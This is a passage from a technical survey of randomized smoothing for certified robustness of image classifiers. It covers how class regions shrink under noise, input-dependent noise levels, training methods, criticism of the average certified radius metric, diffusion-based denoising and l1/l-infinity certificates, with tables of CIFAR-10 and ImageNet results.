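A one-dimensional example shows how this can remove a class completely. Suppose f returns class B between −a and a, and class A everywhere else. At an input x, B's share of the vote is

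Φ((a − x)/σ) − Φ((−a − x)/σ)

At the edge, x = a, this equals Φ(2a/σ) − 1/2. It is below 1/2 for every σ, so any amount of noise shrinks B's region. B's share is largest at the centre, where it is 2Φ(a/σ) − 1. This falls to 1/2 when Φ(a/σ) = 0.75, which means a/σ = 0.674, or

σ = 1.48a

Above this noise level, g never returns B. The region shrinks slowly at first and then disappears abruptly:

| σ | Half-width of B's region in g |
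|---|---|
| 0.5a | 1.00a |
| 1.0a | 0.93a |
| 1.25a | 0.74a |
| 1.4a | 0.48a |
| above 1.48a | none |

In the earlier interval example, a = 0.6 and the threshold for σ was 0.89. Since σ = 1 was above that threshold, g returned A for every input.

With more than two classes, B can win with less than half the vote. Mohapatra and colleagues allow for this by counting a point as still in B's region if B's share is at least 1/c, the smallest share that can win among c classes. With ten classes, this raises the threshold from 1.48a to 7.96a. But CERTIFY requires more than half the vote, so it cannot certify B anywhere once σ exceeds 1.48a.

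In higher dimensions, B loses its majority with much less noise. The noise vector in d dimensions has a typical length of σ√d, so if B's region is a ball of radius R, B loses its majority even at the centre once σ exceeds about R/√d. For R = 1, the threshold is 0.65 in three dimensions, 0.14 in 50 and 0.018 in CIFAR-10's 3,072.

Mohapatra and colleagues prove that smoothing eliminates any bounded decision region once σ exceeds R√(c/d), where R is the radius of the smallest ball containing the region. All possible images fit in a ball of radius √d/2. They conclude that if a class's region lies within the space the training images span, no input can be certified for that class at σ = 0.708 or above, regardless of the number of pixels.

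That condition does not hold for networks trained with enough noise. At σ = 1.0, a noisy CIFAR-10 image is about 55 from the original, while the ball containing every possible image has a radius of only 28. Cohen and colleagues' network still classified 47% of images correctly at this noise level, so its decision regions must extend far beyond the range of real images.

Smoothing can also shrink unbounded regions. If a region is a narrow enough cone, its tip retreats by a distance proportional to σ. For CIFAR-10, this holds for half-angles up to 83°, which includes cones that are nearly flat. Such a region never vanishes, but inputs near its tip change class.

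### Some classes lose much more than others

Regions of different shapes shrink by different amounts, so smoothing can affect classes very unequally. Mohapatra and colleagues smoothed each CIFAR-10 network at the same noise level they had used to train it. At σ = 0.12, accuracy was 67% on cats and 92% on cars. At σ = 1.00, accuracy on cats fell to 22%, while accuracy on ships was 68%. Súkeník and colleagues repeat these figures and argue that the disparity must be dealt with before smoothing can be fully used in practice, for example in systems that classify people.

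The next table gives averages over repeated runs. Misclassified images count as having a radius of zero in the third column and are excluded from the fourth.

| σ | Worst and best class | Average radius, all images | Average radius, correct images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 67.8%, 93.4% | 0.28 | 0.34 |
| 0.25 | 55.4%, 89.2% | 0.42 | 0.56 |
| 0.50 | 42.4%, 81.9% | 0.51 | 0.80 |
| 1.00 | 20.8%, 72.8% | 0.50 | 1.07 |
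| 1.50 | 9.8%, 61.2% | 0.44 | 1.25 |
| 3.00 | 1.2%, 41.0% | 0.32 | 1.80 |

The average radius over all images peaks between σ = 0.5 and σ = 1.0 and then falls, even though the radii of correctly classified images keep growing. Dividing the third column by the fourth gives the overall clean accuracy, which is about 64% at σ = 0.5, 35% at σ = 1.5 and 18% at σ = 3.0.

Mohapatra and colleagues attribute the disparity to shrinking regions, but their experiment does not separate this effect from the loss of information caused by noise. Class accuracies already ranged from 78% to 96% without smoothing, and a class that resembles others would lose more accuracy under noise even if no decision boundary moved.

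Training with noise expands compact regions, which partly offsets the shrinking. Mohapatra and colleagues tried to strengthen this effect by increasing the number of noisy copies of each training image. At σ = 0.5, the worst class's accuracy was 46% with one copy, 51% with ten and 52% with 25, but 0% with 50. They take this as a sign of a fundamental problem with noise training, but the sudden fall to zero could also mean that training with 50 copies failed.

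### Letting the noise level vary with the input

One remedy is to vary the noise level with the input, using a function σ(x) that is small for images near a decision boundary and larger for images far from one. However, the certificate compares the votes at x and x + δ and assumes the same noise level at both. If σ depends on the input, an attacker's perturbation can change the noise level as well as the image. Súkeník and colleagues found that several published methods ignored this, which made their certificates invalid. *Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization* (2025) raises the same objection.

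Súkeník and colleagues also proved that allowing for the change in σ does not help much in high dimensions, because the length of a noise vector reveals its noise level. On CIFAR-10, the length is about 27.7 ± 0.35 for σ = 0.5 and 24.9 ± 0.32 for σ = 0.45. A base classifier could return A when a noisy copy is more than 26.3 from x and B when it is closer. Changing σ from 0.5 to 0.45 would then switch the vote at x from almost all A to almost all B, even with no perturbation. No real network is likely to behave this way, but a certificate based only on vote shares must hold for every base classifier.

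The proof repeats the Neyman–Pearson argument with two different noise levels. The worst classifier's boundary is then a sphere instead of a flat surface. If the noise level falls from σ₀ at x to σ₁ at a nearby input, no certificate from x can cover that input when

log(σ₁²/σ₀²) + 1 − σ₁²/σ₀² < 2 log(1 − pA)/d

A similar limit applies when the noise level rises. For pA = 0.999, σ₁ must be at least 90.8% of σ₀ on MNIST, 95.3% on CIFAR-10 and 99.4% on ImageNet. These limits apply even when the two inputs are almost identical, and become stricter as the distance between the inputs grows.

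Súkeník and colleagues designed a valid method that stays within these limits. It sets σ(x) according to the average distance from x to its 20 nearest training images, and σ changes by only about 1% or 2% per unit of distance. On CIFAR-10, it certified some larger radii when the base noise level was 0.12 or 0.25, but generally did worse than constant noise at 0.5. Clean accuracy (67.3% compared with 67.4% at σ = 0.5) and the disparity between classes barely changed. They concluded that varying the noise had limited potential.

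Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025), in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, showed a way round the limits. The noise level can differ greatly between distant inputs as long as it is constant within each certified ball. Their method has two stages:

1. A smoothed classifier with a fixed noise level looks at the image and chooses σ from a short list, such as 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0. CERTIFY gives a radius within which this choice cannot change.
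2. A second smoothed classifier uses the chosen σ to predict the image's class, and CERTIFY gives a radius for that prediction.

The smaller of the two radii is a valid certificate because every input within it receives the same σ, so the ordinary smoothing theorem applies. Each stage gets half of the permitted failure probability. Sun and colleagues checked their proofs in Lean, a proof-checking language.

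This result is consistent with the impossibility proof, which concerns noise levels that change inside the certified ball. Sun and colleagues credit their success partly to using a Lipschitz argument instead of the Neyman–Pearson lemma, but either argument works once the noise level is constant within the ball.

On ImageNet, they compared their method with fixed noise levels. All three classifiers in the table remove the noise with a diffusion model before classifying the image.

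| Noise level | Clean | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.5 | 74.4% | 64.4% | 52.4% | 34.8% | 0% |
| σ = 1.0 | 56.0% | 47.8% | 37.4% | 29.4% | 24.0% |
| Chosen for each image | 74.0% | 60.6% | 48.0% | 33.6% | 17.0% |

Choosing σ for each image gave a clean accuracy of 70.5% on CIFAR-10, compared with 73.5% for fixed noise at σ = 0.5 and 48.0% at σ = 1.0. It still certified 17% of images at a radius of 2.0, but it did not beat the better of the two fixed levels at any of the radii compared, even though Sun and colleagues fine-tuned only their own classifier. Certification took 60% longer than with a fixed noise level.

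### How much of the loss is avoidable?

Some of the loss comes from noise training, not from smoothing itself. Suppose 60% of the data are copies of the point x = 0, in class A, and 40% are copies of x = 1, in class B. Noise training teaches f to give each noisy input its most probable class, so the boundary between A and B is at 0.5 + 0.41σ². When σ exceeds 1.11, this boundary lies beyond x = 1. The smoothed classifier then assigns both points to A, and clean accuracy falls from 100% to 60%.

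A base classifier with its boundary at 0.5 would misclassify more individual noisy copies, but its smoothed version would classify both points correctly at every noise level, with a certified radius of 0.5. Training rewards accuracy on single noisy copies, while g is correct whenever the correct class wins the vote. Mohapatra and colleagues prove that noise training can fail in a similar way even when the classes are equally common, if one class has a few examples far from the rest.

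A better base classifier can also compensate for shrinking. In the interval example, class B vanishes at σ = 1.5a. If f instead returned B between −1.25a and 1.25a, the smoothed region would again run from −a to a. This works only if the neighbouring classes can lose the extra space. It also restores accuracy but not the full radius: at the centre, the certified radius would be only 0.36a, although the true distance to the boundary is a.

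Experiments also suggest that much of the original loss was avoidable. On ImageNet at σ = 0.5, Cohen and colleagues reported 57% clean accuracy, while the diffusion-based classifiers in the last table reached 74.4%. At σ = 1.0, the figures were 44% and 56.0%. Some of this gain comes from a larger and more accurate network, not from handling noise better.

On CIFAR-10, the same approach raised clean accuracy from 66% to 73.5% at σ = 0.5, but only from 47% to 48.0% at σ = 1.0. At σ = 1.0, the noise has a standard deviation equal to the full range of pixel values, and a 32 × 32 image has few pixels to average it over. The loss of information may therefore be the main obstacle, although a network fine-tuned for that noise level might do better.

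## Training methods and denoisers that reduce the accuracy cost

The smoothing certificate holds for any base classifier f, so developers can improve f without a new proof. Researchers have mainly done this either by changing the training loss so that f's predictions on noisy images are more consistent, or by placing a denoiser in front of an ordinary classifier so that the classifier never has to handle a noisy image directly.

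### What Gaussian augmentation optimises

Cohen and colleagues trained their base classifiers with Gaussian augmentation, which adds random noise to the training images. Sun, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing*, give the loss for one image x as

(1/m) Σ −log F_y(x + η_i)

where m is the number of noisy copies, η_i is the noise added to copy i, and F_y is the softmax probability that the network gives the correct class y.

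The certified radius depends on a different quantity, the share of noisy copies for which the correct class has the highest score. Suppose there are two classes and two networks:

- A cautious network gives the correct class a probability of 0.6 on 90% of noisy copies and 0.4 on the rest. Its average loss is 0.55 and its certified radius is 1.28σ.
- A confident network gives the correct class a probability of 0.99 on 70% of noisy copies and 0.3 on the rest. Its average loss is 0.37 and its certified radius is 0.52σ.

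Gaussian augmentation favours the confident network, although its radius is less than half as large.

Augmentation also does little to raise pA when it is already high. If f classifies 99% of an image's noisy copies correctly, training rarely draws a copy that f misclassifies. Yet the radius is more sensitive to pA when pA is high. Raising pA by one percentage point adds about 0.025σ when pA is near 0.5, but raising it from 0.98 to 0.99 adds 0.27σ.

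### Training for the smoothed classifier

SmoothAdv, which Salman and colleagues introduced in 2019, applies adversarial training to the smoothed classifier. For each training image, it searches an ℓ2 ball for the point x′ that maximises

−log((1/m) Σ F_y(x′ + η_i))

and then trains f on noisy copies of that point. The average is inside the logarithm, so the attack lowers the correct class's average probability. Cohen and colleagues had tried an attack that raised the average loss instead, and found it ineffective. Suppose two noisy copies give the correct class probabilities of 0.9 and 0.0001. The average loss is 4.66, almost all of it from the second copy. An attacker could raise it further by making that copy even worse, which would not change any votes. The loss of the average probability is only 0.80, and the attacker can raise it much further only by lowering the 0.9.

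On ImageNet, SmoothAdv raised certified accuracy from 49% to 56% at a radius of 0.5 and from 19% to 28% at 2.0. On CIFAR-10, its certified accuracies were higher than the accuracies of Cohen and colleagues' networks under attack, so the SmoothAdv networks must be more robust, not just easier to certify. Ordinary adversarial training of f gave noticeably smaller certified radii because it does not prepare f for noise.

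Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2020), in *MACER*, put the certified radius into the loss directly. Votes change in jumps, so their count gives no useful gradient. MACER replaces the vote shares with F̄, the average softmax probabilities over the noisy copies, and minimises

−log F̄_y + (λσ/2)·max(γ − ξ, 0)

where ξ = Φ⁻¹(F̄_y) − Φ⁻¹(F̄_b) and b is the runner-up class. The quantity σξ/2 is the certified radius calculated from averages instead of votes. The second term applies only to images that the averaged probabilities classify correctly, and γ stops it from enlarging a radius without limit. With γ = 8, the value Zhai and colleagues used, the term vanishes once the radius reaches 4σ.

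Average probabilities can be a poor substitute for votes. The average is 0.58 for the cautious network above and 0.78 for the confident one, even though the cautious network has the larger vote share. MACER corrects this by multiplying the logits by 16 before the softmax in the radius term. The averages then become 0.90 and 0.70, almost exactly the vote shares.

MACER trains faster than SmoothAdv because it needs no attack during training. On ImageNet, Zhai and colleagues measured training times of 118 hours for MACER, 193 for SmoothAdv and 54 for Gaussian augmentation. On CIFAR-10, the times were 62, 83 and 1.3 hours respectively.

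Jeong and Shin (2020), in *Consistency Regularization for Certified Robustness of Smoothed Classifiers*, add a simpler term to Gaussian augmentation:

λ · average of KL(F̄ ‖ F(x + η_i)) + μ · H(F̄)

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, measures how much the prediction on one noisy copy differs from the average prediction. The entropy H is largest when the average prediction is spread evenly over the classes, so the second part favours an average prediction concentrated on one class. The average divergence is 0.007 for the cautious network and 0.49 for the confident one. With λ = 1, this difference is enough to make the cautious network's total loss lower.

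SmoothMix (Jeong et al., 2021) trains on points between an image x and an adversarial example x̂ of the smoothed classifier. The mixed input is (1 − t)x + t·x̂, with t chosen at random between 0 and ½, and the target probabilities are (1 − t)F̄(x) + t/C, where C is the number of classes. The network therefore learns to be less confident as the input approaches x̂, which discourages overconfident predictions near x.

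Confidence-aware training (CAT-RS), from 2022, treats easy and hard images differently. Its loss is

(1/M) Σ ℓ_i + λ·[K = M]·ℓ_worst

where the sum covers only the K noisy copies with the lowest loss, out of M. The program draws K at random so that it averages M times the share of copies that f classifies correctly. When f does badly on an image, training therefore ignores most of the copies it gets wrong. When K equals M, training adds ℓ_worst, the loss for the most damaging noise close to the noise already drawn.

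Sun and colleagues compared these methods on CIFAR-10. The table shows their results for σ = 0.5.

| Training | Clean | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | Average certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian augmentation | 68.7% | 45.7% | 23.7% | 9.4% | 0.562 |
| MACER | 64.7% | 49.5% | 34.0% | 19.2% | 0.680 |
| SmoothAdv | 65.3% | 49.9% | 33.7% | 19.5% | 0.684 |
| Consistency | 64.1% | 50.3% | 35.9% | 22.6% | 0.716 |
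| SmoothMix | 60.6% | 49.3% | 37.6% | 26.4% | 0.738 |
| CAT-RS | 62.3% | 50.5% | 38.5% | 27.1% | 0.757 |

Every method lowered clean accuracy at this noise level and raised certified accuracy at the three radii. Zhai and colleagues had reported that MACER did not reduce clean accuracy, but they compared it with a weaker baseline than Sun and colleagues did, who trained theirs on four noisy copies of each image.

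These methods can still reduce the accuracy cost, because they reach a given radius with less noise. At a radius of 0.75, the best augmented network uses σ = 0.5, certifies 34.0% of images and has a clean accuracy of 68.7%. CAT-RS uses σ = 0.25, certifies 48.2% and has a clean accuracy of 76.3%.

### The average certified radius

The last column of the table gives the average certified radius (ACR) over all test images, with misclassified images counted as zero. It equals the area under the curve of certified accuracy against radius. Zhai and colleagues used ACR because two such curves often cross, making it hard to tell which network is better. ACR then became the field's usual summary measure. Sun and colleagues found ten conference papers from 2020 to 2024 that claimed state-of-the-art results with customised base classifiers, and seven of them relied on ACR alone.

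Sun and colleagues argue that researchers should stop using ACR. Their simplest objection is that a useless classifier can score well. Suppose the test images are split evenly between two classes and σ = 1. A classifier that always returns the same class is right on half the images. With 100,000 noisy copies per image, each correctly classified image gets the maximum radius of 3.81, so the ACR is 1.9. A classifier that gets 90% of the votes right on every image classifies every image correctly, but its ACR is only 1.26.

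The ranking can also change with the number of noisy copies. In the same example, the constant classifier has a higher ACR than the other classifier with 50 copies (0.565 compared with 0.544) and 200 copies (0.913 compared with 0.909), but a lower ACR with 100 copies (0.750 compared with 0.756).

ACR also rises far more with improvements on easy images than on hard ones. Raising an image's vote share from 99% to 99.9% adds about as much to the total as raising another's from 0% to 76%, and raising a share from 10% to 49% adds nothing.

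Sun and colleagues tested whether this bias had shaped the training methods. They used the length of each image's loss gradient to measure how strongly the image affects the network's weights. Easy images had 0.45 times as much effect as hard ones with Gaussian augmentation, and 4.28 times as much with CAT-RS.

They then built a method that deliberately favours easy images. After an initial period, it drops training images with a low vote share. It also samples the easiest remaining images more often and replaces random noise with more damaging noise of the same length. At σ = 0.5, its ACR was 0.760, slightly above CAT-RS's, but clean accuracy fell to 59.3%.

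This shows that a high ACR does not require robustness on most images, but favouring easy images does not always hurt the others. At σ = 0.5, dropping the hard training images without the other two changes barely lowered clean accuracy, from augmentation's 68.7% to 68.4%, and raised certified accuracy at a radius of 1.0 from 23.7% to 29.0%. At σ = 1.0, it lowered clean accuracy from 51.5% to 46.8%. On ImageNet at σ = 1.0, CAT-RS matched augmentation's clean accuracy of 43.6% and had higher certified accuracy at every radius tested.

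Sun and colleagues recommend reporting the best certified accuracy across noise levels at each radius, or the whole distribution of vote shares. If one network has more images than another above every vote share from 50% to 100%, it is better regardless of how many noisy copies are used.

### Placing a denoiser before the classifier

Denoised smoothing, which Salman, Sun and colleagues proposed in 2020, uses a base classifier with two parts:

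f(x + η) = classifier(denoiser(x + η))

When a denoiser is placed before a classifier, the certificate covers both, because the smoothing theorem applies to the combination as a single function. If the denoiser restores the image well, the classifier can be an ordinary network that was never trained on noisy images. The first version of this method used specially trained denoisers and certified 33% of ImageNet images at a radius of 0.5, well below the 49% certified with Gaussian augmentation.

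Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, replaced the special denoiser with a diffusion model. Developers build these models to generate images, and train them by adding noise to real images and having the model estimate the originals. At timestep t, the noisy training image is

√α_t · x + √(1 − α_t) · ε

where ε is standard normal noise and α_t falls from almost 1 towards 0 as t increases. Smoothing produces x + η instead, so the program has to convert one form into the other. Multiplying x + η by √α_t gives the image the right scale and the noise a variance of α_t·σ². This matches the diffusion model's noise when α_t·σ² = 1 − α_t, which means

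σ² = (1 − α_t)/α_t, or α_t = 1/(1 + σ²)

The diffusion models used pixel values from −1 to 1, twice the usual range, so σ must be doubled in this formula. For σ = 0.5, the doubled value is 1 and α_t is 0.5. The program finds the timestep with that α_t, which is about halfway through one common schedule. It then multiplies the noisy image by 0.71, runs the diffusion model once, and classifies the result with an ordinary network. CERTIFY repeats this for thousands of noisy copies.

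Image generators usually run a diffusion model many times, removing a little noise at each step. Carlini and colleagues found that a single step works better for randomised smoothing. It gives a blurry but mostly faithful image, while the standard many-step process adds fresh noise each time and tends to produce sharp details that can belong to another class. With a vision transformer on CIFAR-10 at σ = 1.0, a later type of sampler that adds no fresh noise raised clean accuracy from the single step's 50.8% to 54.0%. It needed 35 runs of the diffusion model per noisy copy.

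Training on many noise levels seems to explain much of the diffusion model's advantage over earlier denoisers. On CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5, clean accuracy was 60.1% with a denoiser trained only on that noise level and 72.3% with one trained on the full range.

For ImageNet, Carlini and colleagues combined a 552-million-parameter diffusion model with BEiT, a transformer that classifies 88.6% of unaltered images correctly. The table gives clean accuracy, then certified accuracy at five radii.

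| σ | Clean | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 82.8% | 71.1% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.50 | 77.1% | 67.8% | 54.3% | 38.1% | 0% | 0% |
| 1.00 | 60.0% | 50.0% | 42.0% | 35.5% | 29.5% | 13.1% |

With the diffusion model as the denoiser, clean accuracy is 16 to 20 points higher than Cohen and colleagues reported at the same noise levels. At a radius of 3.0, however, the best specially trained networks of the time did better, with a certified accuracy of 23.4%. Carlini and colleagues suggest that this is because the diffusion model invents content when the noise is very strong. Their sample size probably contributed too. They used 10,000 noisy copies, so certifying a radius of 3σ allows at most three wrong votes (0.03%), while 100,000 copies would allow about 100 (0.1%).

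A better classifier and more training data explain only part of the improvement. With a Wide-ResNet trained only on CIFAR-10, denoising at σ = 0.25 gave 83.8% clean accuracy and 55.7% certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5, compared with 77% and 42% for Gaussian augmentation in 2019. At σ = 1.0, however, the same classifier's clean accuracy was 33.2%, compared with 47% for Gaussian augmentation.

The method needs no new training, but certifying an image is slow. The CIFAR-10 version processed 825 noisy copies a second on a data-centre graphics card, so certifying one image with 100,000 copies takes about two minutes.

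*DiffSmooth* (2023) combines the two approaches by cleaning the image with a diffusion model and then labelling it with a classifier trained for smoothing. It applies a further round of local smoothing to bring the cleaned copies closer together.

### The mismatch between denoised and natural images

A denoised image is not quite a natural one, and a classifier trained on natural images can misread it. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, show where the difference comes from. If the diffusion model estimates the noise as ε̂ when it was really ε, the denoised image is

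x + √((1 − α_t)/α_t) · (ε − ε̂)

The factor in front is the noise level, so the same estimation error does more damage as σ rises.

Carlini and colleagues had already reduced the problem by training the classifier a little further (fine-tuning it) on denoised images. For their CIFAR-10 transformer at σ = 0.25, this raised clean accuracy from 88.1% to 91.2%. Hedayatnia and colleagues argue that random noise produces too few difficult cases. Their method draws random noise, changes it in the direction that most increases the classifier's loss after denoising, and fine-tunes on the result. In the main experiments, it changes the noise only once per training image.

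The table shows their ImageNet results, using the better of two noise levels at each radius. All three classifiers use a smaller version of BEiT than Carlini and colleagues used.

| Classifier | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 62% | 54% | 40% | 30% | 23% | 13% |
| Fine-tuned with random noise | 68% | 59% | 49% | 39% | 32% | 22% |
| Fine-tuned with adversarial noise | 74% | 64% | 56% | 40% | 38% | 29% |

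Clean accuracy at σ = 0.5 was 73%, 76% and 79%. These are large gains, but the test used only 100 images, so each figure has a margin of error of up to about ten percentage points. The improvement at every radius is encouraging, but the results at different radii are not independent because they come from the same images.

On 500 CIFAR-10 images, adversarial fine-tuning raised certified accuracy at a radius of 1.0 from 42.8% to 46.6%. But it gave lower clean accuracy than random fine-tuning at σ = 0.25, so the method does not always improve both certified and clean accuracy.

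### Adaptive denoising

The one-step method adds all the noise at once and then removes it. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (Shpilevskiy, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) instead starts from pure noise and guides the diffusion model towards the input over many steps. Each guided step uses some information from the input, so an attacker who changes the input can influence that step.

The certificate limits this influence with a form of differential privacy, the technique behind the first smoothing guarantee. Suppose that at step t, changing a pixel by one unit moves the output by a_t, and that the step adds noise with standard deviation s_t. The program keeps guiding only while

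Σ (a_t/s_t)² ≤ 1/σ²

After that, it finishes the image without using the input again. The whole process then has the same certified radius formula as ordinary smoothing at noise level σ. The guidance can depend on what earlier steps produced, as long as the total stays within the limit.

The gains so far are small. The table gives certified accuracy at radius 0 on 250 ImageNet images. DensePure, an earlier method, also denoises in many steps. Both many-step methods in the table classify each noisy image by a vote over five denoised versions of it.

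| Method | σ = 1.0 | σ = 1.5 | σ = 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-step denoising | 62.0% | 38.4% | 26.8% |
| DensePure | 61.6% | 45.6% | 31.2% |
| Adaptive denoising | 60.4% | 46.8% | 32.0% |

Adaptive denoising clearly beats one-step denoising at the two higher noise levels, but its lead over DensePure is two or three images. Shpilevskiy and colleagues explain that many-step denoising recovers more detail but can depart from the original, for example by turning a blurry dog into a detailed cat.

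Diffusion models also suit methods that choose the noise level σ for each image, because one model can handle every level. Multiscale smoothing, another method by Jeong and Shin, uses the largest noise level that certifies the image. On ImageNet, it certified 41.0% of images at a radius of 1.0, while the dual smoothing method of Sun and colleagues certified 48.0%. At a radius of 2.0, multiscale smoothing certified 25.2% and dual smoothing 17.0%. Dual smoothing can also use a separate network trained for each noise level, so developers can reuse existing networks.

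### Denoising in other vision tasks

Classification may be an easy case for denoising, because a blurry object's class is often still recognisable. In *Beyond Classification*, Belousov, Pulfer and colleagues (2025) tested four tasks with DINOv2, a general-purpose image network whose features other programs can use. They denoised images at two diffusion timesteps, which correspond to σ of roughly 0.02 and 1.0 under the diffusion model's usual schedule. The table gives results for the smallest DINOv2 network tested.

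| Task | No denoising | Low noise | High noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification accuracy | 94.9% | 95.5% | 80.6% |
| Segmentation overlap | 79.3% | 79.0% | 61.3% |
| Depth error (lower is better) | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.79 |
| Retrieval precision | 84.5% | 83.8% | 62.0% |

Larger networks did not avoid the loss. In the largest, high-noise denoising increased the depth error by 57%.

Low-noise denoising preserved performance but gave little protection. PGD at 3/255 reduced classification accuracy to 46.3%, and an attack that also applies random transformations to the image reduced it to 2.2%, even though neither attack took the denoiser into account. High-noise denoising made every attack tested ineffective.

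Belousov and colleagues conclude that the trade-off between robustness and performance remains unresolved. However, their two noise levels are extremes, and they did not test fixed levels near 0.25 or 0.5, where denoised smoothing has worked best on ImageNet. They also measured performance under attack rather than certified radii.

### Certified accuracy in 2025 and 2026

Hedayatnia and colleagues certified a larger share of ImageNet images than Carlini and colleagues at every radius both studies report, although the small test set makes the size of the difference uncertain. At a radius of 1.0, Hedayatnia and colleagues certified 64% of images, compared with 54.3% for Carlini and colleagues. The best Lipschitz-bounded network of 2026 certified 22.4% at that radius, though it needs only one forward pass.

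On CIFAR-10, the best method depends on the radius. The table takes the best result at each radius from each study.

| Method | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian augmentation (2019) | 61% | 43% | 32% | 22% |
| SmoothAdv with extra data (2019) | 81% | 63% | 52% | 40% |
| One-step denoising, fine-tuned transformer (2022) | 79.3% | 65.5% | 48.7% | 35.5% |
| Denoising with adversarial fine-tuning (2025) | 69.6% | 62.8% | 54.6% | 46.6% |

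Carlini and colleagues list 74.9% for SmoothAdv with extra data at a radius of 0.25, which would put their own method ahead. But Salman and colleagues report 81%, for a network trained first on ImageNet and then on CIFAR-10 with additional unlabelled images. In these studies, certified accuracy at small radii on CIFAR-10 has therefore improved little since 2019, and most of the progress has been at larger radii and on ImageNet.

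Lin and colleagues reported much higher CIFAR-10 figures in 2026, but these do not belong in this ranking because the radii are not certified for the smoothed classifier.

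## Certificates for other norms and in high dimensions

Gaussian noise gives an ℓ2 certificate, but many attacks and benchmarks use the ℓ∞ norm, where a small bound still allows a slight change to every pixel. Every ℓ2 certificate implies an ℓ∞ certificate, though its radius is very small for large images. Changing the noise distribution helps against some kinds of attack but not ℓ∞ attacks, so later methods use more information about the classifier or the image.

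### From ℓ2 to ℓ∞

Gaussian noise suits the ℓ2 norm because its density depends only on the Euclidean distance from the centre. The overlap between the noise distributions around two inputs therefore depends on the distance between the inputs but not on the direction, so the region that Cohen and colleagues certify is an ℓ2 ball. Changing one component of an ImageNet image by 0.5 has the same effect on the guarantee as changing all 150,528 components by about 0.0013, because both perturbations have an ℓ2 length of 0.5.

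An ℓ∞ ball is a cube. At its corners every component changes by ε, so the corners are ε√d from the centre in the ℓ2 norm. The largest cube that fits inside an ℓ2 ball of radius R therefore has an ℓ∞ radius of

ε = R/√d

For ImageNet, √d is about 388, so an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 gives an ℓ∞ radius of 0.0013, or 0.33/255. Image files usually store brightness in whole steps of 1/255, so the ℓ∞ ball of this radius contains no stored image except the original. The ℓ2 ball still contains many other stored images, such as those with a few altered pixels.

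Certifying the usual ImageNet ℓ∞ limit of 4/255 requires an ℓ2 radius of about 6.1, but the largest radius that 100,000 noisy copies can certify at σ = 1.0 is 3.81. Reaching 6.1 would require either raising σ to at least 1.6 with the same number of copies or using about 12 billion copies at σ = 1.0. In both cases, every copy would have to be classified the same way.

The conversion shrinks the radius less for CIFAR-10, where √d is about 55. An ℓ2 radius of 0.5 gives an ℓ∞ radius of 2.3/255, more than a quarter of the usual limit of 8/255.

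### Noise for ℓ1 attacks

The ℓ1 norm of a perturbation is the sum of the absolute changes to all components. It is never smaller than the ℓ2 norm, so a Gaussian certificate with an ℓ2 radius of R also holds for ℓ1 perturbations up to R. In *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes*, Yang, Duan and colleagues (2020) show that other noise distributions can give larger certified ℓ1 radii. Their general method for calculating certificates includes earlier results for uniform and Laplace noise.

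Uniform noise adds a random number between −λ and λ to each component, so the noisy copies fill a cube with sides of length 2λ. A perturbation δ moves the cube, and the fraction that leaves the original cube is at most ‖δ‖₁/(2λ), where ‖δ‖₁ is the ℓ1 norm. The leading class cannot lose more of the vote than this, so it keeps its majority within an ℓ1 radius of

2λ(pA − 1/2)

Laplace noise has a density proportional to exp(−‖η‖₁/λ). Moving its centre by δ multiplies the density at any point by at most exp(‖δ‖₁/λ). The other classes start with a combined share of 1 − pA, which can grow by no more than that factor and has to reach 1/2 to change the prediction. The ℓ1 radius is therefore

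−λ log(2(1 − pA))

The next table compares the ℓ1 radii when each component's noise has the same standard deviation σ, so λ is √3·σ for uniform noise and σ/√2 for Laplace noise.

| Noise | pA = 0.6 | pA = 0.9 | pA = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.35σ | 1.39σ | 1.70σ |
| Gaussian | 0.25σ | 1.28σ | 2.33σ |
| Laplace | 0.16σ | 1.14σ | 2.77σ |

Uniform noise gives the largest radius when the vote is close, and Laplace noise when it is almost unanimous. Uniform noise did best in practice. This table shows certified accuracy on ImageNet, using the best noise level at each ℓ1 radius. The Gaussian row contains the ℓ2 results of Cohen and colleagues, which also hold for ℓ1.

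| Noise | 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 49% | 37% | 19% | 12% |
| Laplace | 48% | 40% | 26% | 19% |
| Uniform | 55% | 49% | 42% | 33% |
| Uniform, with stability training | 60% | 55% | 48% | 43% |

Stability training adds a term to the loss that keeps predictions on noisy images close to those on clean ones. Within an ℓ1 radius of 3.0, three components can change across their full range, or 100 components can change by about eight brightness steps each.

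The best noise for ℓ1 attacks fills a cube, which is an ℓ∞ ball, so it has a different shape from the attack ball. Yang and colleagues explain this with Wulff crystals, which physicists have used since 1901 to describe how crystals minimise their surface energy. When pA is only just above 1/2, the best noise has density contours in the shape of the Wulff crystal for the attack norm, which is a cube for ℓ1 and a sphere for ℓ2.

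For ℓ∞, the crystal is a rhombus in two dimensions and a twelve-sided solid in three. In thousands of dimensions, it is so complicated that drawing noise from it is hard. But a sphere approximates it well, and in experiments, noise with spherical contours, such as Gaussian noise, did better against ℓ∞ attacks than noise with cubic contours.

Uniform noise gives very poor ℓ∞ certificates. If every component of the input changes by ε, the noise cubes of side 2λ around the old and new inputs share only a fraction (1 − ε/(2λ))^d of their volume. For ImageNet with σ = 1.0, even a unanimous vote gives an ℓ∞ radius of at most 0.004/255. Gaussian noise with the same σ gives 1.5/255 when pA = 0.99.

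### Why other noise does not help against ℓ∞ attacks

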